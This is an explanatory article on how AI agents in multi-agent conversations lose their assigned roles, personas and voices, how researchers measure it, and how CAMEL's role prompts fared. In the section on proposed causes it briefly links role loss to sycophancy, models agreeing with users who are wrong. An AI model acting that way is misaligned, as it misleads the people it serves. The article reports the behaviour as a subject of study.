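# Keeping AI agents in their own roles and voices when they converse: the techniques and the evidence

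## How two language models converse and how their roles are lost

In a multi-agent conversation, two or more AI language models exchange messages, none of them written by a person. Developers use these conversations to negotiate for people or firms, to produce artificial dialogues for training and testing other systems, and to divide work, as when one model writes a program and another reviews it. Each model has a role, such as buyer, seller or reviewer, which consists of a job and a set of interests. Many also have a persona (a description of background, traits and manner) and a voice (the wording, tone and perspective that let a reader tell speakers apart). Models can lose all three in a long exchange. For example, a reviewer starts to write the code, a buyer starts to talk like the seller, or two characters meant to differ begin to sound the same.

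### From predicting text to playing a part

A language model is a program that estimates how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) express the estimate as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to every token that could follow the tokens w₁ to wₙ. To get a reply, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete.

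According to Shanahan and colleagues, such a model becomes a conversational partner with the addition of software that alternates its text with someone else's and an opening text that sketches the character it should play. In current systems, this opening text is the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation that set out who the model is and what it should do. An agent is a language model that has a role, a goal and often tools, such as one for looking up a hotel's free rooms, and that acts or speaks in turns. A turn is one message by one agent, and a round is one turn by each agent.

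The character a model plays is not fully fixed at the start of a conversation. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a model picks no object and generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the player regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. A role works in much the same way. The system prompt gives a short sketch, and the conversation adds details that can override it.

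Everything the model can draw on for its next reply has to fit in the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes this window as a kind of working memory. The system prompt, every earlier message and the reply in progress all count towards it. The newest Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and a hotel negotiation of twenty short messages uses a tiny fraction of that. Lack of room therefore does not explain why an agent would lose its role in a conversation of that length, because its full instructions are still in the window when its output departs from them.

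### One sentence, two labels

Developers train chat models on conversations in which every message has a label, usually "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's own, and "system" for instructions. According to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*, the labelled chat is still a single sequence of tokens for the model to continue, and the labels become special marker tokens within it. If the software leaves out the marker that opens an assistant turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

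This format suits one person and one assistant. When two models talk, each writes in the assistant slot and receives its partner's messages in the user slot, so the software has to keep a separate message list for each model. The table below shows both lists for an invented three-message conversation about a hotel booking.

| Entry | Text | In the customer agent's list | In the hotel agent's list |
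|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Different for each agent | system: "You are booking a room for a guest. Spend at most $150." | system: "You take bookings for the hotel. Earn as much as you can on each room." |
| Message 1, by the customer agent | "Do you have a double room for Thursday night?" | assistant | user |
| Message 2, by the hotel agent | "Yes, at $165 with breakfast." | user | assistant |
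| Message 3, by the customer agent | "That is too much. Would you take $140 without breakfast?" | assistant | user |

The hotel agent's turn is next. Its list ends with a user message, so the program requests an assistant message and adds the result to the hotel agent's list as "assistant" and to the customer agent's as "user". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) connected two copies of one chatbot in this way in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. Before its i-th reply, agent B receives [s_B, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁, aᵢ], which is its own system prompt s_B followed by the messages of A and B in order, ending with the one it has to answer. Agent A receives the same conversation after a different system prompt.

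Very little else passes between the two models. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up for commercial agents in which each agent receives only the other's finished messages. Each agent keeps its instructions, tool results and reasoning to itself, and may look things up several times before it answers. For instance, the customer agent's spending limit stays hidden from the hotel agent unless the customer agent reveals it.

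The programmer is responsible for keeping the message lists correct. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that by default stores nothing between requests, so the program sends the whole history every time. The earlier assistant messages in that history need not come from the model. The model has no separate record of its own lines, so it can identify them only by each message's label and content.

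Suppose a programmer keeps one shared list, with the hotel agent as "assistant" and the customer agent as "user", and sends it to both. This history is correct for the hotel agent. But the customer agent receives a history in which every assistant message is the hotel's, and is then asked for another assistant message, so the natural continuation is another line from the hotel. With a third agent, "user" also has to cover two different partners, and the program must write their names into the text to tell them apart.

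Developers can give a model instructions outside the user and assistant turns. The system prompt has its own field, and Anthropic also lets developers send recent Claude models a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original system prompt. A developer can therefore remind an agent of its role without attributing the reminder to either speaker.

### Four failures

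Role flipping occurs when two agents swap jobs. Suppose a planner is meant to give instructions and a programmer to carry them out. They have flipped roles if the programmer writes "Now add a function that checks the dates" and the planner replies with the function.

Shekkizhar and colleagues define echoing as a failure in which an agent abandons its assigned identity and produces language or decisions that fit its partner's. For example, a customer agent is echoing if it tells a hotel agent, "I've put you on the third floor, away from the lift; will you need parking?" Only one agent has to lose its role. The hotel agent may keep its own, in which case both agents speak as the hotel.

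Persona drift is the gradual loss of an agent's assigned persona, whether or not the agent takes on its partner's. For example, a customer agent's system prompt might describe a gruff, thrifty retired sailor. The agent opens with "Too dear. What else?" but twenty messages later writes "That sounds absolutely wonderful, thank you for being so patient with me!" It is still acting as a customer booking a room, but it no longer sounds like the sailor.

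Convergence of voice means that one speaker's language comes to mirror the other's. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, look for it in message length, in the frequency of function words such as pronouns and articles, and in the names and other words that a speaker repeats from the previous message. For example, a customer agent might start out in full, courteous sentences and, after some exchanges with a curt hotel agent, write "Thursday. Double. No breakfast." Either speaker can adapt to the other, so *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measures people and models separately at each turn of their conversations. People adapt to each other like this all the time, which linguists call accommodation. Convergence becomes a fault when the speakers have to stay distinct, as in artificial dialogues meant to represent different people.

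These failures can overlap. Luo and Laban (2026), who present *SPASM*, a system for generating dialogues between personas, include a conversation in which a client asks an adviser for help with financial planning. On its next turn, the client asks the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", and later it offers the adviser emotional support. Luo and Laban count this as both echoing and persona drift. Both labels fit, because the client has taken on the adviser's role and has stopped being an overwhelmed person in need of advice. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that legitimate cooperation can also look like a crossing of roles, as in a medical consultation where doctor and patient pool what they know.

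An agent can also lose its job or its voice while keeping the other fully intact, because the two depend on different features of the text. The job depends on what a message does (asks, offers, refuses, accepts) and whose interests its decisions serve, while the voice depends on the wording. A customer agent that bargains for every dollar in the polished phrases of a receptionist is still doing its job but has lost its voice. If the sailor growls "Fine. I'll knock ten dollars off your bill", he still sounds like himself but is no longer doing his job, since he has no authority to give a discount. Evidence that a technique prevents one of these losses is therefore weak evidence that it prevents the other. A count of completed bookings may miss both, as a booking can go through in either case.

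### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several causes, and so far these are hypotheses. Luo and Laban set out three of them and regard them as complementary.

Ambiguous speaker labels are the most mechanical of these. In the typical case, the shared list described above, a line is worded as the partner's but labelled in a way that leads the model to continue it as its own. Luo and Laban argue that this mismatch makes an agent more likely to write in the wrong role. Giving each agent a separate, correctly labelled list would remove the mismatch but may not fully solve the problem. In the set-up of Shekkizhar and colleagues, each agent already holds its own version of the history, so any echoing there needs another explanation.

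Training is the obvious candidate for why models lose their roles. Developers train chat models to cooperate, explain and make suggestions, and Luo and Laban note that playing a realistic user, who asks questions and pushes back, is seldom a main objective. A model playing the customer therefore writes in the assistant's turn, where it was trained to give helpful replies, but is instructed to do something its training rarely rewarded. Luo and Laban hypothesise that it tends to "snap back" into assistant-like behaviour, especially in long conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues explain role loss in commerce in much the same way. They think the training data contain too many booking agents and sales assistants, because in ordinary use a person plays the customer. They also relate the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. If this is right, models playing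 customers, clients or patients should lose their roles more often than those playing hotels, advisers or doctors. It would also mean that changes to the prompt or conversation history can curb the tendency but not remove its cause.

Feedback between the agents is another possible cause. A model that receives a few examples of a pattern will often continue it, which is less useful when the examples come from another model than when a person supplies them. Suppose the customer agent slips once and offers the hotel advice. The advice enters the hotel agent's history as an example of how the conversation goes, so the hotel agent replies in kind, and its reply becomes another example in the customer agent's history. Luo and Laban suggest that small slips grow in this way until both agents behave alike. A human customer would break the loop by objecting that she is the one who wants a room, but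 two models talking to each other have no human to do this. Feedback would explain equally well why agents lose their distinct voices.

The remaining proposal is that the system prompt's influence fades as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues link this to attention decay, a fall in the weight that the model's attention mechanism gives to the prompt. Some fading is plausible because the prompt becomes a smaller share of the text. A system prompt of 100 words is half of the text after the first 100 words of conversation, and 2% of it after 4,900. Fading can explain why an agent loses its role, but something else has to determine whether it then becomes like the partner it has been imitating or like the assistant it was in training.

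### Where the techniques act

Developers can intervene at five points, and most of the techniques belong mainly to one of them.

- Prompt: role prompts state an agent's job and can forbid it to take its partner's, while persona prompts give it a character. Reminders are short texts during the conversation that tell the agent to keep to its role, and re-injection inserts the full role or persona text again.
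- Message: a message schema is a fixed format with named fields that every message must fill, and one of the fields can be the sender's role. Some teams go further and exchange written documents in place of free conversation.
- History: the software relabels the past conversation from each agent's own point of view before that agent replies.
- Team structure: an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, decides which agent acts next, on what task and with what information. Context isolation gives each agent only its own task and history. A handoff passes work from one agent to another, often with a summary in place of the full history, and a turn limit ends the conversation after a set number of messages.
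- Choice of model: a mixed-model team runs its agents on different underlying models, in the hope that they will have less of a common voice to fall back into.

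## How role keeping and distinct voices are measured

Task completion is the easiest thing to count in a conversation between agents, but it is a poor guide to whether they kept their roles. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the roughly 93% of conversations that ended in a completed transaction, and still found many cases. In one, a dealer's agent asks $35,500 for a car and another $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent replies as if it were the seller, offering to "include the backup camera for you" at $35,000 in total, and the dealer's agent starts the paperwork. The price is $1,000 below what the dealer asked, so the sale would count as a success even if the measure were the buyer's savings. Agents that keep their roles can also score badly on completed sales, because two that both hold firm may never agree on a price.

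### Probe questions

A probe is a test question that an experimenter puts to an agent partway through a conversation. Li and colleagues first let two chatbots, A and B, talk for eight rounds. To test B at a given round, they go back to that point in the transcript, replace A's message with the probe and have B answer again. A short program scores the new answer. This answer is never added to the conversation, so a test at round 3 cannot affect round 4.

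Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts with matching probes and scoring programs. The prompts cover languages, characters, answer formats, memorised facts and multiple-choice answers. For example, when B's system prompt is "Always reply in French", the probe is an ordinary question about what to do in London as a tourist, and the score is a language detector's estimate of the probability that the reply is in French. Some probes make the prompt harder to follow. An agent that has to be joyful must describe its most disappointing experience, and the program rates the sentiment of the reply.

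The same transcript can also show whether B is picking up A's instructions. If A is the joyful agent, the experimenter puts A's probe to B and scores the answer for joy. A falling French score means that B is following its own instructions less closely. If its joy score also rises, B is probably adopting A's instructions.

No simple program can score "gruff, thrifty retired sailor". Luo and Laban therefore compare an agent's answers with its own earlier ones. Before the conversation they ask which values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it at this stage of life. They repeat the questions at set turns, in a separate call that leaves the conversation untouched. An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If u is the vector of the first answer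 and v that of a later one, then

drift = 1 − cos(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Drift is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the sailor's first answer about what motivates him gives u = (3, 4), and his answer at turn 10 gives v = (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5 and u · v = 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the drift is 0.04. At turn 20 his answer gives v = (5, 0), which also has length 5. Here u · v = 15, so the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6 and the drift rises to 0.4.

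This measure compares later answers with the agent's first, so an agent that never took on its persona and gives the same bland answer every time has a drift of zero. It also doesn't distinguish between a shift towards the partner, towards the default assistant, or towards something that came up in the conversation. An agent playing a client who has spent ten turns discussing his debts may well give a new answer about what motivates him, as a real person might.

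### Recited but not shown

A probe's question can also remind the agent of its persona, a weakness that no scoring rule can remove. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, tested this with simulated students who had signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) also uses ADHD, because its criteria describe visible behaviour. Each student talked to a friend about the school day for nine turns, and filled in a symptom questionnaire outside the conversation after turns 3, 6 and 9. Three other models, which had not seen the persona, rated the student's last three turns on the observer's version of the same scale, from 0 to 36.

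Among students with the strongest symptoms, self-ratings changed by 0.1 points over the conversation, while observers' ratings fell by 4.0. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, found a similar gap in 18-turn conversations with seven models. Between turns 6 and 18, self-ratings rose by 0.2 while observers' ratings fell by 3.5. In both experiments, someone relying on self-ratings alone would have concluded that the persona was stable.

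A likely explanation is that the questionnaire names the trait. When asked whether it loses track in lessons, the agent can draw on the persona text still in its context window. Free conversation doesn't prompt for the trait, so the agent may not show it, even without contradicting its persona. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues warn that the lower observer ratings do not prove that the model forgot the persona, since the talk may have moved to subjects where inattention does not show. When they replaced the friend with nine fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, the observers' ratings fell by only 0.1. This fits their warning, although such questions may also draw out the behaviour being rated.

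Self-descriptions can also mislead from the start. In one-off accounts of a school day, models told only that they were students rated themselves 18.2 on average, nearly the same as models given a moderate ADHD persona (18.0). Observers, however, rated the first group 4.4 and the second 16.6.

### Model judges

A reader can judge from the transcript whether an agent kept its role, without asking the agent anything. People read slowly, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that rates or classifies the output of other models. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole dialogue, a description of both roles and a list of warning signs, such as a customer agent writing "We look forward to welcoming you". The judge reported whether an agent had left its role, which agent it was and which message was the first out of role.

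This catches slips that happen between probes. But the verdict is yes or no, so one misplaced phrase counts as much as a complete role reversal. An agent that drops its assigned voice but keeps bargaining for the right side may also pass. Where each role has its own set phrases, as in the role-playing system CAMEL, a program can find role flips with less computation by string matching.

To validate the judge, AI researchers classified 150 conversations without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 91.1%. (The published percentages in fact correspond exactly to 90 conversations, 30 from each of three domains.) Half of the sample consisted of conversations that the judge had flagged and half of ones it had cleared, so guessing would have produced agreement of about 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by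 chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.911 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.822,

where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers confirmed 86.7% of the conversations that the judge had flagged, and it had flagged 95.1% of those in which they saw echoing. They worked from the judge's own prompt, however. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o applies this definition of echoing much as people do, and weaker evidence that the definition covers every loss of role.

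Shekkizhar and colleagues also had four judges assess the same 100 conversations from each domain. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Judge | Found echoing in | Agreement with GPT-4o | Flagged, though GPT-4o cleared it | Cleared, though GPT-4o flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-120B | 38.3% | 88.9% | 11% | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 40.9% | 82.8% | 15% | 2% |
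| GPT-4.1 | 46.2% | 79.6% | 19% | 1% |

The other three judges flagged nearly everything that GPT-4o flagged, and much more. The four judges seem to differ mainly in how readily they call something echoing. Absolute rates therefore depend heavily on the judge, so two experiments with different judges could report 28% and 46% for the same conversations. Comparing two techniques is safer when the same judge scores both.

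Shekkizhar and colleagues' echoing rates are about right by the standard of their human reviewers. The paper suggests the rates may be too low, because GPT-4o was the most conservative judge. But if GPT-4o flags 28 conversations in 100, reviewers would confirm about 24 of them and, at the error rate in the validation sample, find echoing in about 3 of the other 72, for a total of 27 or 28. By the same standard, the other judges overcounted echoing.

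Human readers do not fully agree either. Luo and Laban had two trained annotators label the same 200 conversations for echoing. They agreed on 92.0%, but kappa was only 0.72 because most conversations contained no echoing, and two people who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. Qwen-max, the judge in that experiment, was correct on 97.4% of the conversations it flagged but missed about 14% of those in which the annotators saw echoing.

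Long conversations may be harder to judge. In *Stable Personas*, agreement among the three model raters fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18 (1 is perfect agreement). Their average ratings closely matched those of five psychologists (0.95), but that comparison used 20 single narratives and no conversations.

### Comparing voices

Voice is harder to identify from a single message, so most measures of it compare many messages. Luo and Laban join all of a client's messages from one conversation, embed the result and find the conversation with the nearest vector. They count a hit if the client in that conversation had the same persona. The hit rate ranged from 50% to 99%, depending on which models were talking, compared with about 2% when the persona labels were shuffled.

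They also use the silhouette score to measure how well conversations with the same persona cluster together. For each conversation, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to other conversations with the same persona and b is its average distance to conversations with the nearest other persona. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.8, which indicates a tight and separate cluster. If a rises to 0.4, the score falls to 0.2. Average scores for different pairs of models ranged from 0.10 to 0.68.

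Both measures probably overstate how much of a persona's voice comes through. Each persona comes with an occupation, a city and a problem to discuss, so two conversations about an accountant's pension will score as similar however the accountant talks. The measures show that the persona affected the text, but the effect may be mostly on subject matter.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, reduce this problem by subtracting the average vector for a topic from every message on it. They had models debate 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. The debates between copies show where each model ends up without another model's influence. Pair contraction measures how much closer two models end up when they debate each other. If their final messages are 10 units apart when each debates its own copy, and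 6 units apart when they debate each other, the contraction is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Claude Haiku drew its partners strongly towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners' styles.

Ko and Geiping's score for the separation between models is less informative. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own end points. They treat values above one as evidence of separation, but the ratio is always above one because the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread of both. Two groups with the same centre and equal spread would score two, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

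Stylometry measures style through countable features and can work without embeddings. It needs a baseline, because any two speakers on the same subject will share some words. Blevins and colleagues had models take over one speaker's turns in existing human dialogues. They scored how similar each reply was to the previous speaker's message, then did the same for the human's original reply and for a random utterance from the same collection. For message length, similarity is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the two lengths, so a reply of 10 words to a message of 30 scores 0.5. The models usually matched the previous speaker better than a random utterance did, and often better than the human had.

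That formula is symmetric, so it cannot show who adapted to whom. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* uses a measure that can: how often a speaker uses a feature right after the partner has used it, minus how often the speaker uses it in general. An agent that uses a negation in 30% of all its replies, but in 50% of its replies to messages containing one, scores 0.20. In real ChatGPT conversations, the models adapted to users about twice as much as users adapted to the models on function words (0.068 against 0.035) and three times as much on nouns (0.442 against 0.141).

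Unrelated conversations can serve as the baseline for conversations between two agents. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave copies of GPT-4o different ways of talking and paired them up. Grammatical constructions that an agent used in the second half of a conversation were more likely to have appeared in its partner's first half than in a speaker's first half from an unrelated conversation. They also followed one pair through 506 conversations, and the two agents' grammar grew steadily more alike.

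Similar wording does not always come from the partner, though. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other, then built artificial pairs by matching up messages from agents that had never talked. The agents' wording overlapped almost as much as possible, and equally in the real and artificial pairs. Human players' wording overlapped more in the real pairs. The GPT-5 agents apparently sounded alike because they were the same model doing the same task, whereas the agents of Kandra and colleagues started out different and so had room to converge. Without artificial pairs as a control, an experimenter could easily conclude that the conversation caused a similarity that was there from the first message.

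The result also depends on which feature is measured. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) found no significant convergence on any single measure of sentence complexity in dialogues involving language models.

### The Vendi Score

Experiments on diversity often need one number for how many different things a group of agents has written. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, supply one that reads as an effective number of distinct items. The user first chooses a function that gives the similarity of any two messages, here from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The similarities of all n messages to each other form an n × n matrix K. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated like the shares of n species in a population. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

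VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The measure runs from 1, when all messages are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) also explains.

If four messages form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs, the rows of K are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The eigenvalues of K/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The zeros add nothing to the entropy, which is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2. The score is therefore exp(ln 2) = 2, the number of distinct messages. If three messages are identical and the fourth has no similarity to them, the eigenvalues are ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score drops to about 1.75. Two identical pairs with a similarity of 0.5 between them also score about 1.75.

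The Vendi Score doesn't account for who wrote each message. It is 2 whether the customer agent wrote both messages of one pair and the hotel agent both of the other, or each agent wrote one message from each pair. The agents have distinct voices in the first case but can't be told apart in the second. Nonsense can also raise the score, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using it together with a measure of quality. The choice of similarity function matters just as much. A function based on meaning may treat the sailor's "Too dear. What else?" and a receptionist's courteous request for a cheaper room as nearly the same message, although a test of voice should detect the difference.

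## CAMEL: role prompts that forbid switching places

The simplest way to keep agents in their roles is to order them not to switch. Li, Hammoud and colleagues built a system around such orders in *CAMEL* (2023), in which two chatbots work through a task with no person in the conversation. Both ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so current models may have quite different failure rates from those in *CAMEL*.

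A person supplies an idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. One agent turns the idea into a specific task, such as building a bot that follows opinions about a share on social media and trades on them. Two other agents then take turns playing their roles. The "AI user", here the trader, gives instructions one at a time, and the "AI assistant", here the programmer, carries them out. These names describe only the agents' jobs, since both are chat models and write in the assistant slot. The trader first tells the programmer to install the necessary Python libraries, and the programmer replies with a list of them and the commands to type.

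Li, Hammoud and colleagues had the model list 50 occupations for each side and ten tasks for every pair of occupations. They used these to generate AI Society, a dataset of 25,000 conversations.

### Inception prompts

The technique is called inception prompting because people write prompts only at the start. The two agents then prompt each other until the conversation ends, with no reminders of their roles.

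The two system prompts are nearly the same, with the roles swapped. With the roles filled in, the programmer's prompt begins "Never forget you are a Python Programmer and I am a Stock Trader", followed by "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The "I" is the partner, so the prompt reads as if the trader had written it. The trader's prompt swaps the occupations and replaces the ban on instructing with "You will always instruct me". Each agent therefore has both jobs in its context and is clearly told which one is its own.

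Other lines in the prompts set the format of every message. The trader must write "Instruction:" and one order, then "Input:" and any further information, or "None". The programmer must open with "Solution:" and end with "Next request." Li, Hammoud and colleagues chose the trader's format partly because developers can use such pairs directly as training data. Each label also belongs to only one role, so a program can easily spot some swaps.

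The programmer's prompt is stricter about staying in role than the trader's. It specifically forbids the programmer to give instructions, while the trader's prompt has no specific ban on offering solutions. The trader's prompt has only the general ban on flipping roles and an order to add nothing beyond the instruction and input.

### Four failures and five stopping rules

Li, Hammoud and colleagues describe four ways the conversations went wrong. The table lists the prompt lines and stopping rules relevant to each.

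| Failure | Example | Prompt lines | Stopping rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role flipping | The assistant gives an order and the user follows it | "Never flip roles!" for both, "Never instruct me!" for the assistant | The conversation ends as soon as the assistant gives an instruction |
| Repeated instructions | The assistant sends the user's instruction back instead of carrying it out | No line against repetition as such, but the assistant must write a specific solution after "Solution:" | None specifically |
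| Empty ("flake") replies | "I will write a script", with no script | Solutions must be specific, preferably with implementations and examples | None specifically |
| Endless loops | The agents thank each other or say goodbye over and over | The assistant asks for the next request, and the user sends a code word when the task is done | The conversation ends at the code word, after three rounds without an instruction from the user, at the model's token limit or after 40 messages |

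In one case of role flipping, the AI user gives the assistant access to a folder of translated documents. The assistant replies with an "Instruction:" of its own, asking for the first document to review. The AI user, which was meant to be in charge, then answers like an ordinary chatbot, apologising that as an AI language model it has no access to the documents.

Questions from the assistant can cause the two agents to switch roles, because they invite the user to answer. In the version of CAMEL for programming tasks, the assistant's prompt therefore forbids questions. It also requires the simple present tense, which rules out "I will".

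The loops show why some rules have to be enforced from outside the agents. In one conversation, the assistant says that the two seem to be stuck, but they keep saying goodbye. An agent in this set-up can only send another message, so a program has to end the conversation. The 40-message limit also controls cost, which grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length because every request contains the whole history.

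These rules keep the dataset cleaner by ending conversations, which they did often, but they don't return an agent to its role. In AI Society, the most common reason a conversation ended was that the assistant gave an instruction, even though "Never instruct me!" is among the first lines of its prompt. Some of these failures may have been milder, because if the program recognised instructions by their label, an assistant that merely repeated the user's "Instruction:" would also have triggered the rule.

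### The flips that remained

In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) searched the AI Society conversations for role flips by string matching. They counted a flip when a message from the AI user contained "Solution:" but not "Instruction:", or when one from the assistant contained "Instruction:" but not "Solution:". They classed messages with both labels as normal and those with neither label as interruptions. Many of the interruptions were apologies or empty praise.

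By this measure, 2.94% of the conversations contained a flip, and every flip was by the AI user. Many conversations had ended because the assistant gave instructions, but the stopping rule probably cut them off before the offending message entered the dataset. An AI user, by contrast, could offer solutions for up to three rounds before a rule applied. If so, the 2.94% leaves out the flips that CAMEL's rules cut off, and the rate for both agents together was much higher.

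The one-sided result is therefore poor evidence that training pulls agents back towards the assistant's role. The conversations that CAMEL cut off fit that idea badly, because in them the assistant was leaving the role it was trained for. Imitation of the partner would explain them better.

The "flipped" label covers a wide range of behaviour, as two conversations show. In one, an actor (the assistant) helps an accountant (the AI user) with financial statements. After three instructions, the accountant apologises for a nonexistent error and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction, which the actor does. The accountant then writes "Solution: I will enter all the expenses", and the actor answers "Next request, please." The accountant has taken over the actor's task, perhaps because bookkeeping is an accountant's job. CAMEL paired every occupation with every other, so many pairs had an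 unnatural division of labour.

In the other conversation, a zoologist suggests three guest speakers to a social media manager. The manager sends the same suggestion back word for word, including the label "Solution:". The zoologist moves on to the next part of the task, and the manager goes back to giving instructions on its next turn. The manager slipped for only one message and the agents didn't swap roles, yet string matching counts both conversations the same way. It would also miss an AI user that wrote a finished program under the heading "Instruction:".

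The actor's replies include "Solution: I will retrieve the bank statements for the past three months". This reply has the required opening but contains no solution.

Interruptions often came before flips. They occurred in 26.12% of conversations, and 8.22% of those conversations also contained a flip. From these figures, the flip rate in conversations without interruptions works out at about 1.1%. Where both occurred, the interruption came first in 88.8% of cases. Das and colleagues suggest that confusing replies from the assistant may disorient the AI user, as a stray apology seems to have done to the accountant. But both events are more likely in long conversations, and interruptions are so much more common that they would often come first anyway.

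### Does the risk rise with length?

Flipped conversations had 20.1 messages on average, compared with 14.4 in the whole dataset. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that the model finds it harder to keep its role as a conversation goes on. However, a longer conversation also has more chances to go wrong. If p is the risk of a flip in each message by the AI user, and the risk never changes, the chance of at least one flip in k such messages is

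1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.4%, the chance of at least one flip is 2.0% over 5 messages and 7.7% over 20. The longer conversation is nearly four times as likely to contain a flip, even though the AI user is no more likely to flip in its last message than in its first.

A constant risk could produce the whole difference in length. When p is small, the chance of a flip is nearly proportional to length, so long conversations are over-represented among the flipped ones. Flipped conversations then have an average length of about μ + σ²/μ, where μ is the mean length of all conversations and σ is the standard deviation. With μ = 14.4, an average of 20.1 requires σ² = 5.7 × 14.4 ≈ 82, so σ is about 9 messages. That is plausible when some conversations stop after a few messages and others run to 40. The stopping rules distort the comparison further, because conversations cut short by the assistant's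 instructions lower the overall average.

The position of the flips is better evidence of whether the risk rises during a conversation. Das and colleagues found that the first flip rarely came within the first six messages. The AI user writes three of those six, and about seven messages in an average conversation. Its opening message can hardly be a flip, since there is no solution yet to imitate, which leaves two of about six messages. If the risk were constant, roughly a third of the flips should therefore fall within the first six messages. If they are rare there, the risk rises after the opening exchanges. Finding out whether it keeps rising would require dividing the number of first flips at each position by the number of conversations that got that far without one.

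The rate of flips also differed about tenfold between some of the occupations given to the AI user, such as web developer and accountant, each with 500 conversations. At the average rate, 500 conversations would contain about 15 flips, so chance alone could produce a three- or fourfold gap between the highest and lowest of 50 occupations, but probably not a tenfold one. Das and colleagues found that neither conversation length nor how predictable the text was to a language model explained the gap. They suspect that the model handles some occupations worse than others, but the tasks also differed between occupations, so the occupation itself may not be the cause.

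### Did the prohibitions help?

Agents still flipped roles despite an explicit and emphatic ban. CAMEL-AI, the project that maintains the software, still includes "Never flip roles" in its built-in prompt rules and advertises "zero-role-flip" collaboration, a standard that the 2023 conversations did not meet. The flip rate might have been far higher without the ban, but neither CAMEL nor *Under the Surface* compares the same prompts with and without it. Shekkizhar and colleagues later tested firmer role prompts in their customer and seller conversations.

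CAMEL reports two variations. One removed the assistant's fixed format, "Solution:" and "Next request", and the other kept the prompt but gave both agents a plan of subtasks in advance. With either change, fewer conversations ended because the assistant gave an instruction, and considerably more ended with the AI user declaring the task done. Empty replies also became more common.

The drop in role flips after removing the fixed format is surprising, and may be partly due to how flips were measured. An assistant that writes free prose can give orders without the label "Instruction:", and a rule based on that label would miss them. This can't explain the effect of the plan, which left the format in place. Perhaps the assistant had less reason to take the lead when both agents already knew the next step.

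CAMEL's results on tasks look much stronger, but they measure which solutions people preferred, not whether the agents kept their roles. On 100 AI Society tasks, people preferred the agents' solution in 76.3% of 453 votes and a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo in 10.4%; the rest were draws. Because the comparison is between a two-agent conversation and a single answer, it cannot isolate the effect of the role prompts. It also favours CAMEL, because the stronger GPT-4 turned each conversation into a final solution, while the single answer got no such editing.

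*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of extra wording about roles. The researchers gave 1,200 software tasks to each of two teams of agents, ChatDev and MetaGPT, running on small models, and counted the tasks in which any agent did work that belonged to another's role. Adding examples of agents keeping to their roles and overstepping them reduced the share of such tasks from 42.67% to 25.92% in ChatDev and from 25.33% to 18.75% in MetaGPT. The original prompts already assigned roles, so these gains came from making the boundaries more explicit.

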